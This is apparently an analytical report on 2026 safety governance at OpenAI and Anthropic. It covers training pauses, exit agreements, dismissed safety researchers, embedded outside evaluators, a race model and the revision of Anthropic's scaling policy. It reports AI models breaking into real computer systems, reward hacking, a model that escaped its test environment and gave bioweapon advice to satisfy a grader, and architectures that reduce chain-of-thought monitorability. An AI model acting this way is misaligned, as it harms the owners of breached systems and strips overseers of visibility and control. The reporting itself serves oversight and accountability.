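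The break-in is even harder to blame on the Superalignment team's missing compute in 2023. The team had planned to develop automated searches for bad behaviour in models, which might have helped. But its research could have failed with any amount of compute, and the break-in happened three years later.

The decisions about the two Astra models look more like a working budget. In each case OpenAI's own tests found the hazard, and the company held the model back before customers could use it. The first delay came during a scandal, when releasing a model that was good at hacking would have been hard to defend. GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example because the fault was in its behaviour, and OpenAI had promised in 2025 to start blocking launches for such faults. The September pause is a mixed case. It followed another lapse, in an environment that OpenAI had just rebuilt, but the company stopped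 after a much smaller incident than the one in July.

OpenAI probably spent too little on containing and monitoring its models before July 2026, and the August pause was partly a result. By the autumn it was willing to pause over less serious problems. This is an improvement, but a few months under close political scrutiny aren't enough evidence that it will last.

The Next Web suggested in August that the test would be whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI disclosed the September pause itself, but the public learned from a newspaper that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

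On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during internal use, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements give them less access than employees have, although Altman pledged in September that evaluators would get the same.

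The first assessments cover how the models behave and how well the safeguards work. They don't cover how much compute, staff or time OpenAI gives to safety, so anyone checking another promise like the one it made in 2023 will still depend on what the company publishes and what its employees are free to say.

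## OpenAI: exit agreements and dismissed safety staff

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing most of their wealth if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company or telling anyone that the agreement existed. OpenAI has since dropped the agreement. It has also dismissed employees who worked on safety or opposed a product, but it denies that their views were the reason.

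### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, meaning they earn it in stages by staying at the company. According to documents that Vox published in May 2024, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Employers usually offer severance pay in exchange for a promise of silence, but OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned.

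The secrecy also misled outsiders. When former employees may not criticise a company or reveal that they are barred from doing so, their silence looks like contentment. The small number of complaints from former employees was poor evidence about OpenAI's safety work, because the company had suppressed criticism.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The company had hired him in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and in 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that it should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024. His vested equity was worth about $1.7m, most of what he owned, and he was prepared to lose all of it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

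After Vox revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it would remove the clause from its standard papers and release former employees from it. It also said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That is a weak defence, because the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. Vox then reported that he had signed the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, which included broad powers to cancel it. His signature doesn't prove that he knew how OpenAI treated departing employees, since he may not have studied every clause, but the documents do show that the threat had a basis beyond the exit paperwork.

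### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed. Several people still at OpenAI kept their names off it because they feared retaliation. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested pay because of such criticism
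- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

By then OpenAI had promised to meet much of the first demand. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said employees already had an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline doesn't meet the second demand, because a regulator or outside expert would hear of a concern only if the company passed it on.

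The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets an employee decide whether the other channels have failed and whether the secret is really about risk, and a mistake could help a competitor or a hacker. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the group without charge, supported it on the grounds that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

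The exit papers had discouraged public criticism. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from going to the government. They alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process.

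### Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister led the team that wrote the rules on how people may use OpenAI's products. In early 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her that January, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and had told colleagues she doubted that OpenAI could keep erotic content away from teenagers.

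OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The sequence of events doesn't favour either side much, since a manager can oppose a product and also treat a colleague unfairly. But OpenAI named an offence, so investigators could question the colleague and any witnesses, and Beiermeister knew which accusation to answer. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn say they never learned exactly what they had done.

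### What the three researchers were working on

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were all concerned with keeping AI systems under human control. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-wrote, on the chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. People can read these notes and sometimes catch a model planning something harmful. Investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face break-in by reading such notes.

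OpenAI's Astra model writes down less of its reasoning. A language model passes information through a series of layers before it produces each piece of text. In most models the information only moves forward, but Astra sends some of it back for another pass. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, at lower cost. The drawback is that it does more of its thinking before it writes anything down. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its documentation for Astra. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the calculation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, though he too worried about losing the ability to monitor models.

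*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking AI companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni sent it to about two dozen colleagues, including Pachocki. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

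Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the break-in. He told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, she coined the term "pacing" for this, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter supporting it in July.

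### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

The investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and asked to see messages exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these chats to delete automatically. Korbak had been contacting Greenblatt through Signal and OpenAI's own messaging system. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse records of the break-in. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

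About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

The researchers said OpenAI put nothing in writing about what information they had mishandled. Each later described the reason OpenAI gave them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher tells it | The researcher's answer |
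|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked secrets | He never shared any |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

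OpenAI says this account is incomplete. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders said the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They said they would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has not said publicly what the misconduct was.

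### The researchers' letter

The statement was a reply to a letter that the three had sent to OpenAI's board members and safety committees and then published. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety experts. They also asked for clear rules for such contacts, so that everyone would know what was allowed. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an apology.

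OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz noted that the company would have said so even if it disagreed. Publishing the rules would be more convincing, because employees could hold the company to them.

### What each account explains

OpenAI's account fits the order of events. A news site published a secret, the company looked for the source, and it found staff exchanging self-deleting messages with someone it suspected. OpenAI had legitimate reasons to protect the secret. Rivals could copy a design that makes a model cheaper to run, and a leak could encourage a race to build models that nobody can monitor, which the researchers themselves feared. The Free Press Journal reported that the police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic, which was giving METR broad access at the time, also told its staff not to share model architectures.

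But the account has large gaps. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

The researchers think OpenAI punished them for their safety work. This would explain why three prominent internal critics left on the same day, and why the reasons they were given were so vague. It doesn't explain as well why OpenAI had tolerated them until then. The company had named Korbak to the team working with METR, and he had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so.

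Balesni and Korbak coordinated with outside evaluators, which gave them more chances than other employees to break a rule about sharing information, and more reason to use whatever app the evaluator used. An investigation would therefore probably have reached them early, whether it was an honest search for a leak or a search for an excuse to remove them.

Balesni has raised a third possibility, that OpenAI ran a poor investigation while its staff were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer. This would explain the muddled reasons even if no one intended to punish dissent. But colleagues who work with evaluators would have little reason to feel safer, since they could lose their jobs through the same kind of mistake.

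### Why outsiders cannot tell

Understanding AI pointed out that a company that had dismissed people for speaking up would deny it. A company that had dismissed them for a real offence would also deny that it was for speaking up. If an observer considers the two explanations equally likely, and thinks OpenAI would issue the same denial 99% of the time in either case, the denial does not change the odds. The researchers' denials are weak evidence for the same reason, since someone who had leaked a secret would probably deny it too.

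A written reason for dismissal would help because it commits the company to a charge that the employee can rebut. When OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, for example, it accused him of leaking. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. People can still disagree about the dismissal, but they know which document is in dispute.

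Mowshowitz thought the specific explanation had made OpenAI look worse. If he was right, the company had learned that vagueness is safer. A company may also have respectable reasons for saying little, such as protecting employees' privacy, avoiding a lawsuit or not revealing more about the secret itself. Any of these motives could explain its silence.

### Records that would settle the dispute

OpenAI should have most of the relevant records, including its rules on outside contacts as they stood in the summer and any message authorising Balesni to talk to Greenblatt. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Comparing the internal and shared versions of his proposal would test that claim. Requests to the IT department and the mailbox's logs would test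 Wang's account.

The researchers' Signal messages may be gone because they were set to delete themselves. Korbak calls this a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it does protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But it also destroys the best evidence that a conversation was innocent, which made it harder for the researchers to clear their names.

If managers first discussed dismissing the three before the phone inspections, the Signal chats were probably a pretext. The treatment of other employees would be stronger evidence. If ten people had used unapproved apps to talk to outsiders, the likely explanation would be retaliation if OpenAI dismissed only the two who had campaigned against Astra's design, and discipline if it dismissed all ten. At Uber, half of the operators caught using phones kept their jobs, so a written rule alone is weak evidence of how a company normally enforces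 it.

Both explanations could be partly true. Someone may have broken a rule, and a manager tired of their criticism may have chosen the harshest penalty. Judging whether the criticism mattered requires knowing whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less critical employee for the same breach.

The question can be answered without publishing any secrets. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could read the files and announce only its conclusion, though people would trust an outside lawyer or judge more. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's lawyers may obtain internal records, but their case is about incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models, and the dismissals may never come up.

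### Are OpenAI's employees afraid to speak?

Korbak said in October that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that they would hide problems from the evaluators. Pamela Mishkin, another former employee, said the dismissals would discourage dissent. These people know the company well, but they are all critics of it, and the frightened colleagues have not spoken for themselves. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the dismissals. Either fear or ordinary discretion about a personnel matter could explain their silence.

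In its defence, OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day. It also signed agreements with outside evaluators six weeks after the dismissals, although the researchers had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end that work. Neither point shows whether someone with a serious new concern would now report it. Staff can argue openly about research and still avoid the contacts that got their colleagues into trouble.

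An anonymous survey like Boeing's in 2016 would be better evidence, particularly if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October. Public dissent is a rougher measure. Wang counted 1,386 signatures on the July letter and guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of the staff at frontier AI companies. If a similar letter drew far fewer signatures from OpenAI but as many as before from its rivals, the dismissals would be a plausible cause of the drop.

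Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who cannot see the evidence have to guess which contacts are safe. Cautious employees will avoid some contacts that OpenAI would have allowed. Clear written rules would reduce this problem with almost no loss of secrecy.

### What outside evaluators may see

The evaluators depend on these employees to tell them where to look. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the evaluators' own announcements set out much narrower terms.

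Apollo Research may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

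Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a reasonable guard against rumour, especially since Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule on unapproved contacts is harder to defend, because an employee worried about retaliation would have to let the company know about the conversation before it properly began. OpenAI could allow private interviews and still remove secrets from the report afterwards.

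The non-profit Transluce agreed to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the review, which runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve the staff. Transluce can read the models' raw chains of thought and ask for more access, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements with OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full findings.

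However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so under this rule the company and its board could know about a serious hazard without the public learning of it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies how models process information internally, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may make the models safer but will do less to inform outsiders. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four will check whether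 OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

The terms are better than those of the summer in one respect, because Apollo and Transluce may both say how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, they wrote a 61-page report for the company but could publish only a summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

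The three dismissed researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he asked colleagues why evaluators were still bargaining over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised them.

By December Apollo was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might not reach a definite answer. OpenAI said the pilot would give Apollo models, training records, monitoring data and help from staff. Apollo could complain publicly while its team was still working there, whereas the 2024 exit agreements would have barred a departing employee from doing so.

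## Anthropic: a pledge to pause and its revision

OpenAI paused training in 2026 after its models had broken into another company's systems. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 it promised to pause before its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to contain, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone can leave the world less safe. Yet in the same year it moved engineers off its products, delayed some of its training and gave outside evaluators desks in its offices.

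### The promise of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Its models at the time were level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

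Anthropic promised to have security against theft ready before it trained a level 3 model, and protections against misuse ready before it released one. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow only fourfold before the next test, so Anthropic should still catch it before it reached that level.

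Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. A footnote ruled out continuing on the grounds that other companies' models were already just as dangerous. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards imminent global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

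The pledge reserved time for safety work, which safety staff elsewhere found harder to get than any other resource. Reviewers at Google and Microsoft had to persuade a product manager to accept each delay, whereas at Anthropic a test result was supposed to determine in advance whether to delay.

Anthropic had already dropped part of the plan by 2025. It had promised to work out the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without the detailed level 4 tests, as *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in the newsletter Obsolete. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had since defined level 4 thresholds in general terms. The central promise was still in force that month. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models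 capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard by itself.

| Subject | 2023 | February 2026 |
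|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause whenever the required safeguards aren't ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Competitors' models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Anthropic may cite them if it publishes its reasoning |
| Safeguards | Specific measures for each level | Company plans, plus a standard of argument recommended to the industry |
| Money | Plan finances to support a pause | No equivalent clause |
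| Public reporting | Test results where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside review | Help from outside experts in testing | Compulsory for the most capable models if Anthropic heavily redacts the public report |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. Anthropic will hold back such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

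The two promises leave out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models, Anthropic has no clear lead, and it is satisfied with the precautions of only two of its three rivals. Neither promise would apply. Anthropic could still choose to wait, but the policy would not require it to.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because others are just as dangerous, the policy requires it to publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to get governments to act. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. The trust is an outside body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose some of the company's directors.

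### Reasons for the change

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons and to switch on its level 3 protections in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. It also counted as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these frameworks also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

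Anthropic cited three problems. First, its tests had been less decisive than it expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it had supported was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Second, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

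The last of these is a good reason to rewrite a promise, because a company that cannot meet a standard has to pause for ever, ignore the standard or weaken it. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but chose to admit the problem instead. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason, because under the old policy Anthropic had handled unclear results by applying the stricter safeguards, and it could have kept doing so wherever they were feasible.

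Critics can also object that Anthropic gave up the pledge before it ever had to pause. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, pausing while careless competitors went on, had "not yet arisen". Obsolete had asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. That objection fits version 3.0 less well, because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and anyone relying on the 2023 version now knows that Anthropic will reconsider as that moment approaches. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

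### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the logic behind Anthropic's worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

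A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability lead of 0.2 over team B, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know this. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win by choosing just under 0.4. B would then have nearly a 40% chance of a safe victory, worth almost 0.4, whereas letting A win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B would choose to win. If A chooses 0.4, B has to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth less than 0.2. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B has no reason to go lower. B settles at 0.2, and A would lose if it raised its own safety level. A wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

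With two teams, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| A's lead | Enmity | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A developer with a bigger lead can be more cautious with less risk of being overtaken, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to neglect safety.

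The same example can test the claim that pausing alone makes the world less safe. If A makes a binding pledge of full safety (s = 1), B no longer has to be reckless to win. It can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to slightly over 20%. But if B is careless by habit and stays at 0.2 whatever A does, A's pledge lets B win and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

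Anthropic's argument therefore depends on why its competitors take risks. Its restraint should help if close competition from Anthropic drives those risks, but it lets the least careful developer win if they would take the same risks anyway. OpenAI's shortened tests, which insiders blamed on competition, point to the first explanation. But the insiders named three other competitors, and a pause by Anthropic would not have removed the pressure those companies created.

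### Where the model fits the industry

The model captures how closely the leading developers follow one another and how little they can verify about each other's precautions. Its assumption of a single finish line fits less well. AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company in second place can still earn billions and catch up later. A pause of a few weeks therefore doesn't end a company's chances, though it might in the model.

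In the model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, but in 2026 AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems. When every developer can cause an accident, a company that stops removes at least its own share of the danger. The model also assumes that each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. But Anthropic found the level 3 protections affordable, and some safety work, such as removing broken training tasks, probably also improves the product.

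The model also has no government, and its teams cannot make agreements. Anthropic's strongest case for coordination is that a government or an agreement between the teams could change the outcome.

### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, describes the response and several earlier decisions.

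| Decision | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding three days of training on the model Mythos Preview | February | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| Freezing changes to training environments for about a month | April | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could check them |
| Moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | From early April | More capable models and wider use of AI agents were outpacing the company's defences |
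| Halting outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | After the July incidents | The break-ins |
| Pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks | After the July incidents | The break-ins |

Anthropic had moved the 150 engineers months before the break-ins, so the move was not a response to them. Researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent two months on the project, their work adds up to 25 years. Not all of that counts as safety spending, since reliability also helps to sell the product.

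The April freeze covered the tasks, called environments, that models practise on during reinforcement learning. If a task is faulty, a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic had been producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and returned them to use only after repairs.

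To see what it might have avoided, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Publicly released models did nothing as bad in the hacking simulations. The experiment is good evidence that faulty training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour. It doesn't measure how much the freeze reduced the risk, because the model was trained on a concentrated set of faulty tasks. Anthropic also said that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings about faulty environments, and that remaining flaws may have contributed to the July incidents.

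The pauses after July were mostly for repairs, as with OpenAI's in August, though Anthropic paused only its riskier training environments. Its security drive in the spring had overlooked tests run by outside companies. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In a later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

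A less visible lapse had lasted even longer. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were supposed to protect its stronger models starting in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. The older, stricter policy was in force for most of those eleven months, so a firm promise did not ensure the safeguard was running. Anthropic disclosed the gap in one of the risk reports that version 3.0 requires, which is a point in favour of the new policy.

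### Coxon, the pacing letter and Amodei's essay

Some employees wanted the company to go much further. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans, and later testified about his concerns. He left before his equity had vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of acting for money, though it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right. He was free to speak, since Anthropic had promised in its February policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

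Others called for restraint without resigning. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff signed July's industry-wide open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In its August post, Anthropic distinguished between a company putting safety before speed in its own decisions, as it said it had done that year, and slowing the whole field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. It said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing the field as soon as possible. The mechanism would have to be lawful because competitors that agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law.

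Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but did not commit to slowing down alone.

### Constraint or choice

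Anthropic has the money to pause. It raised $65bn in one funding round, more than six times what Epoch AI estimated it had spent in all of 2025, although its costs have grown since. But by pausing, it risks losing its position in the industry. According to Anthropic, a responsible developer that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence other developers, and those with the weakest protections then set the pace.

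This is a real constraint on a long, complete halt, because competitors would keep training and Anthropic cannot make them stop. The argument is much weaker for short or partial pauses, since Anthropic made several in 2026 and remained one of the leading developers. A company could also use it to defend almost any decision to continue, because it can nearly always find a less careful competitor. OpenAI could make the same argument about Anthropic. If every developer correctly argues that the others haven't stopped, they all continue.

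The claim that Anthropic cannot slow down alone describes the problem fairly but does not fully justify the policy, because Anthropic had other ways to respond. It could have kept the duty to pause for a fixed period, say three months, and dropped only the duty to wait indefinitely. It could also have promised to stop if particular competitors did the same under outside inspection. Version 3.0 contains a similar conditional promise, but it requires evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic judges that evidence itself.

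Anthropic's efforts to remove the constraint would help show whether the constraint is a reason or an excuse. Amodei's essay and the company's support for coordinated pacing count in its favour. A published offer would count for more if it stated how long Anthropic would pause, which competitors would have to join and who would check compliance. Any competitor that refused the offer would then have to explain why.

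### Reporting a breach

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must also be able to report it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board on reports every quarter, including those that prove unfounded. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, and can choose whether to tell the public.

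Most employees also receive the full risk reports, so hundreds of people can compare the public version with what they know and notice if it is misleading. This gives Anthropic's channel an advantage over a general hotline.

However, the channel covers breaches of the policy, and the policy now forbids less. In 2023 an employee who saw Anthropic training a dangerous model without the required safeguards could have reported a clear violation. Version 3.0 might permit the same training because of what competitors are doing. Someone who thinks the company is moving too fast has no breach to report. The goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* are public targets that Anthropic grades itself on, so missing one isn't a breach either.

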